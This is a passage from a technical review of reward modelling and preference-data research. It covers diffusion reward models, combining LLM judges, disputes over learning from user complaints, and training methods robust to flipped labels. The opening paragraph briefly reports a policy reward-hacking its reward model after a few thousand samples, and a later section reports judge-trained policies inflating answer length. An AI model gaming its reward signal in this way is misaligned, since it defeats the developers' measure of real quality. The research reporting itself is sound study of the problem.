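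Some of that stability probably came from how the team computed the reward. The generative model compared each reply with a reference reply and gave an all-or-nothing reward, while the scalar model scored each reply alone. When the scalar model also used a reference, reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. The team also found that all-or-nothing rewards helped. This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants to keep information about divided opinion, because all-or-nothing rewards remove that information but may be harder for a policy to exploit.

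### Adding the user to the input

A profile of the user can justify a firm verdict. Suppose 60 users want comfort and 40 want practical advice. A reward model with no information about the user can match at most 60 of their 100 choices, by always choosing the comforting reply. If it could identify each user's type perfectly, it could match all 100, and its verdict for each user would not need to reflect the split.

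If the model's profiles identify either type of user correctly 80% of the time, following them matches 80% of choices. Always choosing comfort matches 60%, so following profiles helps only if they are more than 60% accurate, and does harm if they are less accurate than that. Even at 80% accuracy, a model trained to match labels would give a firm verdict for the 20% of users whose profiles were wrong.

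Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures do not show how much the profile contributed, because the training also changed other things. A direct test would pair the same two replies with conversations from different users and check whether the model's preference changed as those users' own choices did. Saito and colleagues' weak results on detecting dissatisfaction suggest that inferring much about a user from a few messages will be hard.

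Another option is to state the preference explicitly, as Jia and colleagues did by giving their reward model a written criterion. The model then doesn't have to infer the user's type, but someone else has to find out which criterion the user would endorse.

### Rewards with more than one peak

Suppose ten people rate an answer from 0 to 4, and six give it 4 while four give it 0. The average is 2.4, so an ordinary reward model would score this answer slightly higher than one that everybody rated 2.

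Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, replace the single score with a distribution of possible ratings. They use diffusion, best known from image generators, in which a network starts with random noise and removes it step by step. A language model with 8 billion parameters first reads the prompt and the answer. Its internal state at the last token guides a small second network, which turns noise into ratings over ten steps. Running this 32 times with fresh noise gives 32 sets of ratings for the same answer.

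For training, the researchers take a known rating r₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

r_t = √ᾱ_t × r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t increases, so later steps contain more noise. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the noise in it. If similar answers received ratings of both 0 and 4, the network can learn to produce ratings near either value. Models that assume a bell-shaped distribution have to put a single peak somewhere in between.

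The main version learned from 569,000 answers with ratings for up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. A second version learned from preference pairs, which have no ratings, so the researchers gave the chosen answer a target of +0.5 and the rejected one −0.5, and added a Bradley–Terry loss. If answer A is chosen over answer B in 60% of the labels, A's target is +0.5 for those labels and −0.5 for the rest, so the targets have two peaks whether people firmly disagree or some labelled by mistake.

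Wang and colleagues compared the main version's output with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. The Wasserstein distance in the table is the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures compare the share of each rating. Lower is better for all three. The "same for every answer" row uses one overall distribution of ratings.

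| Quality | Method | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same for every answer | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same for every answer | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model was closer on all three measures for helpfulness, but a method that doesn't use the answer was closer on two of them for correctness. The sampling procedure may be partly responsible, since it uses a setting that exaggerates the influence of the particular answer, so the samples are not simple draws from the distribution the network learned.

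The model produced separate peaks more often when people disagreed. Its helpfulness ratings had separate peaks for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of answers whose human ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of answers that people gave both low and high scores.

Separate peaks are only a weak sign that people disagree, though. Human helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43.5% of all answers. Together, these figures imply that the model shows separate peaks for about 45% of answers, and that people substantially disagree on about 53% of those, only modestly more than for answers overall.

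On ordinary accuracy tests, the diffusion model averaged 66.2%, compared with 62.3% for a scalar model trained on the same ratings. A model that assumes a bell-shaped distribution scored 66.1%, so accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer a distribution with several peaks to one with a single peak. The best scalar model in the comparison, also with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9%, but it probably had far more training data, so its higher score is little evidence about which design is better.

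The spread of the samples has some practical use. Leaving out the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain results raised accuracy on helpfulness in one benchmark from 80.8% to 88.1%. Ranking answers by the average rating minus 0.4 standard deviations improved results by less than 0.4 percentage points.

Subtracting part of the standard deviation from the average favours uncontroversial answers. In the example above, the divisive answer has an average of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96, so its score falls to 1.6. An answer that everybody rated 2 keeps its score and now ranks higher. This penalty may be sensible for medical advice, but in creative writing it would lower the score of an answer that most people loved.

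Developers can average the 32 samples to get a single reward for training the policy, but averaging hides the split again. A policy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the scalar reward model whose language model Wang and colleagues had reused. This small gain suggests that the rewards were useful, but it doesn't show that the policy served a minority any better.

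Two other methods keep more than one score without using diffusion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability distribution over quality and treats a preference as the chance that one answer's quality exceeds the other's. Bradley–Terry is a special case in which the distribution has a fixed, single-peaked shape. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward functions so that their combined predictions match the observed split in preferences. For a 60:40 split, six of ten functions could favour A and four could favour B. A developer would still have to decide which functions the policy should follow.

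### When LLM judges disagree

Liu and colleagues, who trained a small model with five different LLM judges, also tested ways to combine two judges. They first weight each judge by its confidence. The judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers read the probability it gives to each of the five digits. From these they calculate an expected rating E and a variance, and set

weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

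Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, and the other puts half on 1 and half on 5. The first has an expected rating of 4, no variance and a weight of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted average is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

The second technique drops answers on which the judges disagree. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If the two ratings of an answer differ by more than 1.2 points, the researchers replace its reward with the average reward of the remaining answers, so the policy learns nothing from it. In the example, the ratings differ by only 1 point, so the answer would stay in.

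The table shows scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The small model scored 0.257 before training.

| Judges and method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Both, confidence weighting only | 0.330 |
| Both, dropping only | 0.295 |
| Both, weighting and dropping | 0.364 |

With this pair, neither technique helped on its own, but together they beat the best single judge by 0.025. Dropping did help with another pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek, raising the score from 0.307 to 0.347. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers, so the scores could have favoured a policy trained with it, but the combined method still came first when a different model graded them.

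The results are very sensitive to the cut-off. On a smaller set of questions, dropping about 5% of answers raised the Gemini and DeepSeek score from 0.314 to 0.330, while dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. It is hard to see why dropping 2% should do so much harm. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this pattern, and perhaps part of the gain. The reported margins of error for HealthBench cover the choice of test questions but not differences between runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the improvement over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant across five training runs of each version.

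Disagreement between two LLM judges also differs from disagreement between people. One judge may have misread a criterion that every patient would understand in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping answers on which the judges disagree could remove cases where only one judge correctly noticed a safety problem. Conversely, if both judges have learned to give the majority's verdict with certainty, they will agree on every 60:40 pair, and the filter will keep all of those pairs.

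Model judges can agree about length, which often divides human raters. When Liu and colleagues trained their model with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 43%. With DeepSeek as the only judge, it rose to 76%. If both judges favour long answers, comparing their ratings will not show that many people would have preferred a shorter one.

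## Are users' comments too noisy to learn from?

Users can tell a model what to change in a written complaint, but not with a preference label. Researchers disagree about whether this information helps in practice. In 2025, Liu, Zhang and Choi concluded that users' comments are a noisy learning signal. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that comments help a great deal and that the usual evaluations miss the benefit.

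### The case that comments add little

The argument for "yes, too noisy" has four premises:

1. If complaints contain useful information, a model that reads one should write a better answer than the same model without it.
2. Answers written with the complaint were no better.
3. If complaints are useful for training, a model trained on those answers should improve more than one trained on answers written without complaints.
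4. It usually did so on one benchmark of short questions, but not on a harder one.

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested the second premise on 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat in which the user had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini produce two new answers to each original request: a rewrite based on the request, the old answer and the complaint, and a fresh answer based on the request alone. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the models that had written the old answers, mostly Vicuna-13B in LMSYS and 2023 versions of GPT in WildChat.

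A scalar reward model then scored the answers with and without the complaint added to the request. The table shows how often the first answer in each comparison scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, not shown | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite against fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Rewrite against old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
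| Fresh answer against old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |

Even when the scorer saw the complaint, the rewrite did no better than the fresh answer on LMSYS and slightly worse on WildChat. This may be because a stronger model often avoids the problem without being told about it. If the user with the status email had asked GPT-4o-mini instead, the first draft might have been short enough.

The drop from 48% to 19% is weaker evidence against the rewrites. When a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, a scorer given only the first message has no reason to prefer the vegan version, and may mark it down for leaving out the cheese. The low score doesn't show that the rewrite failed this user, but it does suggest a problem for training, because a model that learns to give this answer to the original request won't have the second message either.

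The complaints also did little to identify the answers that most needed replacing. When the scorer was not given the complaints, it rated the fresh answer higher than the old one for 88% of randomly chosen requests, about the same as for requests that had led to complaints.

### Training on the rewritten answers

To test the last premise, Liu, Zhang and Choi trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers. Each training set had 20,000 conversations, with new answers to random requests, new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, or answers rewritten using the complaints.

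They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions written by researchers, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from the same source as WildChat. WildBench questions average about 500 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the scores are averages over five training runs.

| Training data and model | MT-Bench: fresh, random | MT-Bench: fresh, complaints | MT-Bench: rewrites | WildBench: fresh, random | WildBench: fresh, complaints | WildBench: rewrites |
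|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the rewrites gave the best MT-Bench score in three of the four cases but the worst WildBench score in all four. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before any of this training, and training on the rewrites lowered that score.

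Using only whether the feedback was positive or negative was no more reliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi also tried KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, without needing pairs of answers to compare. It left Vicuna's MT-Bench score about the same and lowered its WildBench score to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral's scores rose, but mostly by far less than they did with GPT-4o-mini's answers.

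Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench questions already contain clear instructions, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those instructions less closely. The pasta example shows how this could happen. If 100 people ask for a recipe and only the five who want it vegan complain, every rewrite in the training set will be vegan.

### What the old answer may have done

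GPT-4o-mini saw both the complaint and the weaker model's answer when it wrote rewrites, but saw neither when it wrote fresh answers. Seeing the old answer may have cancelled out some of the complaint's benefit.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that errors and habits of style in earlier answers can carry over into new ones. They gave four models real conversations, mostly with the original answers left in. In one conversation, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for another, t-SNE. With the old code in its context, the model copied a setting that didn't belong in the new method and introduced a bug. Without the old code, it wrote a correct program.

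Replacing each old answer with a one-sentence summary often gave results at least as good as keeping the full history, according to an LLM judge. Removing the old answers entirely reduced quality slightly, since some requests refer to them. For example, a model can't tell what "the second one is not working" means without the list it gave earlier.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to revision itself. In a task of predicting IMDb ratings, language models usually made each other's reasonably good answers worse by revising them. Human revisers did no net harm, whether the first answer came from a weak model, a strong model or another person. No user had complained about the answers the models revised, so the result only suggests why rewrites made after a complaint might disappoint.

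A fairer test would have included a third answer, written from the request and the complaint but not the old answer. If it had beaten the fresh answer, the complaint would have been useful and the old answer would have been the problem.

### Planting errors to test the comments

Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this confound by having a model revise the same earlier answer twice, once with the comment and once without. They also planted the errors themselves so that they would have cases in which the comment was certainly right.

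They started with 500 difficult requests from Arena-Hard, a benchmark based on real users' questions about software, mathematics and logic. Each request had an answer from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a flawed version of each answer for each kind of error, which produced 2,000 flawed answers.

| Planted error | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversed cause and effect | High inflation made the bank raise rates → raising rates caused the high inflation |
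| Missing crucial detail | Delete the inactive accounts → delete all accounts |
| Swapped name or thing | Import the pandas library → import the numpy library |
| Reversed logic | Install only if the user is an administrator → install only if the user is not |

Human annotators checked 64 of these and judged that 92% of the answers were wrong. The method worked less well on creative writing, where only 59% of the altered answers were wrong, so the main results exclude it.

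Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short comments in the style of a hurried user. One explained how to fix the error (for example, "You put < instead of >"), another identified the problem without solving it ("Check your if statement"), and the vaguest said only that the answer was wrong ("Nope").

Gemini 3 Flash itself and a much smaller, weaker model, Qwen3-8B, revised the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the planted error. It always had the comment explaining the fix as a reference.

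| Comment given to the reviser | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, the paper's main text gives 77.9% with the full comment and 42.7% without it, but its detailed results by error type average to the figures in the table. The gain is more than 30 points either way. The researchers tested the two vaguer kinds of comment on only 400 flawed answers each. Even a bare "Nope" seems to help, although it made Gemini 3 Flash slightly worse at correcting reversed causes.

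Don-Yehiya and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM, a collection of public chat datasets. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints when it saw them and 70% when it didn't. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 53% and 26%.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that recent models can use good feedback. It let models make up to five attempts at a task. On one set of reasoning problems, no model solved more than about 14% of the tasks through independent attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% when it received a critique after each failure. However, the feedback in these experiments came from test results or from models that could sometimes see the grading criteria, so it was far better than what most users provide.

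### Why a judge may miss the improvement

The comments helped the models fix errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose the revisions written without them. It compared the revisions without seeing the comments. On the real complaints, it chose the revision Gemini 3 Flash wrote without the comment in 55% of cases and the one written with the comment in 33%.

That preference could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where, according to their earlier test, only the revision with the comment had fixed it.

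| Cases | Reviser | Number | Judge preferred revision with comment | Judge preferred revision without comment | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Their explanation is that finding an error and recognising its correction require the same knowledge. Suppose a program contains "<" where it needs ">". A model has to detect the wrong sign to repair the program without help, and a judge has to detect it to choose correctly between the repaired and unrepaired versions. If the judge misses it, both versions look correct, and the judge may choose the one with clearer headings. A reviser given the comment "You put < instead of >" doesn't need to find the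 error itself.

To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, one made with the comment and one without. In each pair, only the revision made with the comment had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose the corrected revision in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance. GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51 on questions it had answered correctly itself and 0.28 on those it had got wrong. When it could also see a correct answer written by a person, agreement rose to 0.86 and 0.80 respectively. This suggests that giving the judge the missing information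 is a practical remedy.

However, the link between solving and judging may be weaker than these results suggest. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, which tended to call answers correct even when they were wrong. After accounting for whether the judged answer was correct, the correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. The tendency to call answers correct can't explain the results from Krumdick and colleagues, because each of their pairs contained exactly one correct answer. But questions that are hard to answer may also be hard to judge for other reasons, such as length.

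The results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest that missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash had needed the comment, it was right only 54.4% of the time when judging its own revisions, but 72.2% of the time when judging Qwen3-8B's revisions for a subset of the same cases. The judge's knowledge was the same, so the difference must have come from the revisions.

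Style is a likely explanation. Without a comment to direct them, the models changed tone and formatting more and content less. When style was held constant, the judge preferred the original answer to a copy with planted errors at least 96% of the time. It seems to miss errors more easily when the two answers also differ in many other ways.

### How strong the reply is

The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The evidence from real complaints is weaker because "resolved" means only that the revision did what the complaint asked. A reviser that has read the complaint therefore has an advantage on this test, even if the complaint is mistaken. For example, if a user complains that a correct date is wrong, changing the date counts as resolving the complaint.

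The automatic verdict also agreed less closely with human annotators on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24 on 63 complaints) than on planted errors (0.81 on 94 errors). If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, these values correspond to agreement on about 70% and 92% of cases. The researchers used the same verdict to decide in which cases the judge should have preferred the revision with the comment, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real complaints may be mistakes in the selection.

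A revision can also resolve a complaint and still be worse overall. Yen and colleagues found that models sometimes addressed all the feedback but broke something that had worked before. Don-Yehiya and colleagues told their automatic judge to check for this, but their human annotators said they couldn't rule it out because the answers were so long and varied. The team also found it too difficult to have people compare the revisions directly, so the study has no human judgments of which ones were better.

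Finally, it matters more with real users that the judge doesn't see the complaint. A capable judge can find an error in a program without being told about it, but can't work out from the request alone that a user wanted a different kind of example. In the experiments by Liu, Zhang and Choi, showing the complaint to the scorer raised the rewrites' win rate over fresh answers on LMSYS from 19% to 48%. The 34% in the reply may be low partly because the judge didn't see the complaint.

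### Personal wishes and general corrections

The two studies also selected complaints differently. Liu, Zhang and Choi used every complaint their detector found. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% that a language model classified as applying to everyone. They told the model to keep complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing crucial information, and to reject those about taste or personal circumstances.

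If about half the complaints in the earlier study were also personal, many of its rewrites would have suited the user who complained but been poor examples of how to answer anyone else. This could help explain the low WildBench scores, but nobody has repeated the training without the personal complaints.

When a user asks for a recipe and then asks for a vegan one, the user means the second request and a model can follow it easily, so it isn't noise in the sense of a mistaken label. But it's a mistake to treat it as a correction to the original answer. If the training example includes both messages, the vegan recipe is a good response for anyone who writes them. A system could also store the preference and use it only for that user.

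Personal and general complaints are not always easy to tell apart. The classifier's instructions gave "Make it shorter" as an example of a personal preference. A classifier following that example might reject the complaint about the long status email, although the user had asked for a short one. It has to compare the complaint with the request to recognize that the model didn't follow instructions.

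### Where the dispute stands

Liu, Zhang and Choi showed that rewriting answers in response to unfiltered complaints doesn't reliably beat asking a stronger model to answer from scratch, and that training on the rewrites can do harm. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that accurate comments help models repair their answers, and that an LLM judge's scores can fail to reflect the improvement. They compared revisions only with other revisions, so they haven't shown that a repaired answer beats a fresh one from a stronger model. This gap matters less when the complaint is about a developer's best model, because the developer has no stronger model to ask.

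The reply doesn't overturn the training results either. It predicts that its findings will apply to training, but it includes no training experiments. A biased judge also probably doesn't explain the whole drop on WildBench. GPT-4 was much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter models it graded, and the reply's results suggest that judges make fewer mistakes when they are much stronger than the model they assess. The same judge also gave the rewrites higher scores on MT-Bench.

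The evidence therefore shows that treating every complaint as a correction for everyone is a poor way to use users' comments, but not that the comments in general are too noisy to learn from. To settle the rest of the dispute, researchers would need to train models on general complaints alone, with and without the old answers in view, and have people who know the subject compare the results.

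## Training methods that tolerate wrong preference labels

A preference label comes without an explanation, so a developer who suspects that some labels are wrong usually can't tell which ones. Researchers have developed training methods meant to work despite the wrong labels. Most of these methods assume that each pair has one correct label and that some labels were flipped at random. This assumption fits accidental mistakes well but fits disagreement, missing opinions and flattery poorly.

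### What random labels do to a reward model

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) replaced increasing shares of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones and trained a reward model on each version. The labels have seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better), and the reward model learns which score gaps correspond to each level. A random label favours the wrong answer three times in seven, so randomising 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of them.

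The researchers tested each reward model on two benchmarks with clean labels, where it had to give the better answer a higher score. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Labels randomised | Labels reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

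In experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, training with 25% random labels matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.9 points. They write that performance matches the baseline, and the RewardBench drop could be chance, since scores varied by a similar amount in a second experiment. There, they moved labels up or down by one level, and the RewardBench score was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels moved but 84.6% with all of them moved. Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so this experiment mainly shows that errors in the strength of a preference do little harm.

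Random labels reduced accuracy more where the better answer was harder to recognise. With half the labels randomised, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 89.7% to 87.8%, while accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 80.4% to 61.9%.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this pattern. It analyses DPO and related losses in a simplified setting, where the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters and each cluster has its own preferred reply. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the error on new examples stays close to zero until nearly half the labels are flipped. If the clusters overlap, accuracy declines with far fewer flipped labels, and the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of flipped labels.

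The formula reflects how wrong labels cancel out right ones. When e is 0.2, 80 of every 100 labels are right and 20 are wrong, a net of 60 in favour of the better answer. When e is 0.4, the net is only 20. The signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e while the random variation stays large, so training needs about 2.8 times as many labels at 20% noise as it would with none, and 25 times as many at 40%.

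Im and Li checked the theory by flipping labels in sets of statements that express a particular attitude. Llama-3.1-8B separated statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" more clearly than statements about a "desire to remove safety precautions", and it stayed accurate on the first set with more labels flipped. The separation was larger in an instruction-tuned version of the same model and smaller in a 3-billion-parameter model. The statements are much simpler to judge than comparisons of long answers, and the labels were flipped regardless of what the statements said.

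### Correcting for a known error rate

If developers know how often labels are flipped, they can change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published a version of this method for DPO, called robust DPO, in 2024.

Let L(w,l) be the ordinary loss for a label that prefers answer w to answer l, and L(l,w) the loss for the opposite label. The aim is a corrected loss L* that equals the clean loss on average, whichever answer is really better:

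(1 − e) · L*(w,l) + e · L*(l,w) = L(w,l)

(1 − e) · L*(l,w) + e · L*(w,l) = L(l,w)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, removes L*(l,w). Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the result is

L*(w,l) = ((1 − e) · L(w,l) − e · L(l,w)) / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss gives the recorded label a weight above 1 and subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. The table shows the corrected loss when the model scores the truly better answer 1 point higher than the other.

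| Assumed error rate | Weight on recorded label | Weight on opposite label | Loss if the label is right | Loss if the label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 1.65 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | −1.69 | 3.31 |

At an error rate of 0.2, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the loss for a clean label. The average is also 0.31 at an error rate of 0.4, but the two possible values are 5 points apart, compared with 1 in ordinary DPO. With the same flipped labels, the variance of the loss is 2.8 times that of ordinary DPO at an error rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. The correction therefore removes the bias but makes the loss estimate from each training batch much less reliable.

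The corrected loss also encourages overconfidence. The ordinary loss levels off near zero once the model is sure of a label, but with e at 0.2, the corrected loss keeps falling by about 0.33 for every extra point in the gap. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a model that can memorise individual pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap on each one, including those with flipped labels.

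Label smoothing uses the same two losses but adds them: (1 − e) · L(w,l) + e · L(l,w). This trains the model toward less extreme probabilities than the labels imply, whereas robust DPO trains it toward more extreme ones.

Robust DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO in a later test on two base models. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dataset and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Robust DPO won 57.4% of these comparisons and ordinary DPO won 58.0% when training started from one base model. With the other, they won 59.9% and 60.2%.

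### Limiting the influence of suspicious labels

Other methods don't need to know the error rate. They reduce the influence of labels that the model finds hard to believe. R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that wrong labels are rare outliers. It gives every pair i an extra number δᵢ, which can explain away a label that the scores don't support, and charges a penalty λ for using it:

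−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|

Training alternates between updating the scores and updating the δ values. For most pairs the best δ is zero. When the label contradicts the scores strongly enough, the best δ rises above zero, which caps the label's influence on the scores at λ. The theoretical guarantee requires the share of wrong labels to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, so it doesn't apply when that share stays at 20%.

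R3M limits the influence of an extreme label but doesn't eliminate it. Fujisawa and colleagues propose Hölder-DPO, in which a label's influence on the trained model falls back to zero as the label becomes more implausible. They prove that DPO, robust DPO and three other variants lack this property, which statisticians call redescending.

Hölder-DPO replaces the measure of distance between the model's predictions and the labels. Let s be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Ordinary DPO minimises −log s, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. With its default setting (γ = 2), the loss that Fujisawa and colleagues use in practice is

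−3s² + 2s³

This is 0 when s is 0 and −1 when s is 1, and it is almost flat at both ends. A label to which the model assigns a probability near zero therefore hardly affects training.

The next table compares how strongly one label affects the scores under each loss. A negative gap means the model currently scores the rejected answer higher.

| Current gap in favour of the labelled answer | DPO | Robust DPO (e = 0.2) | R3M (λ = 0.5) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
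|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Robust DPO strengthens DPO's tendency to learn most from labels that contradict the model's ranking, whereas Hölder-DPO learns mainly from pairs in which the model favors neither response strongly. This protects Hölder-DPO from flipped labels, but it would also ignore a correct label on a pair that the model has confidently misranked.

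Hölder-DPO uses the same idea to find wrong labels. After training, it estimates the share of flipped labels from the pattern of the s values and marks that share of the pairs, starting with the lowest s. Fujisawa and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences and flipping up to 40% of them. The estimates were accurate up to 20% noise and then levelled off. At 40% noise, the default setting estimated 24%, though 93% of the labels it marked were flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the labels it marked were flipped. A developer who doesn't know the true rate has no obvious way to choose between these settings.

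On the multilingual dataset with 40% of the preference labels flipped, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons with one base model and 64.7% with the other, about 5 percentage points more than ordinary DPO in each case.

### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

The size of any correction depends on the error rate, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the rate for five datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability.

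| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Hölder-DPO estimates that about 25% of the preference labels are wrong. Im and Li cite earlier work that puts the share at 25–30%.

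The higher figure may partly reflect how Pan and colleagues prepared the data. They counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice its number of training pairs, which suggests that they labeled every chosen answer good and every rejected one bad. But a chosen answer may be only the less bad of the two, so a classifier could reasonably mark its "good" label as wrong even though the rater made no mistake.

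The 47.8% figure for SHP can't be an ordinary error rate in any useful sense. If that share of the labels had been flipped at random, training would need about 500 times as many examples as with clean labels, and the dataset would be almost worthless.

Some of the flagged labels may also reflect disagreement about what to judge. Fujisawa and colleagues read the HH-RLHF pairs that their method had flagged and found that in many of them, the user asked for information that a model should refuse to give, and both answers gave it. A rater whom Anthropic had asked to judge helpfulness could easily choose an answer that looks wrong when judged on harmlessness.

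Removing the marked pairs improved the results. Ordinary DPO trained on the cleaned dataset beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original, with GPT-4 as the judge. The pairs were therefore unhelpful for this kind of training, but that doesn't show their labels were wrong.

### Estimating which labels and raters to trust

A label is more likely to be correct if it comes from someone who is usually right. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each rater's reliability and each label's correctness together. It uses expectation–maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two steps to estimate unknowns that depend on each other.

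In the first step, the method combines the rater's current reliability η with the probability p that the policy gives to the label. The chance that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

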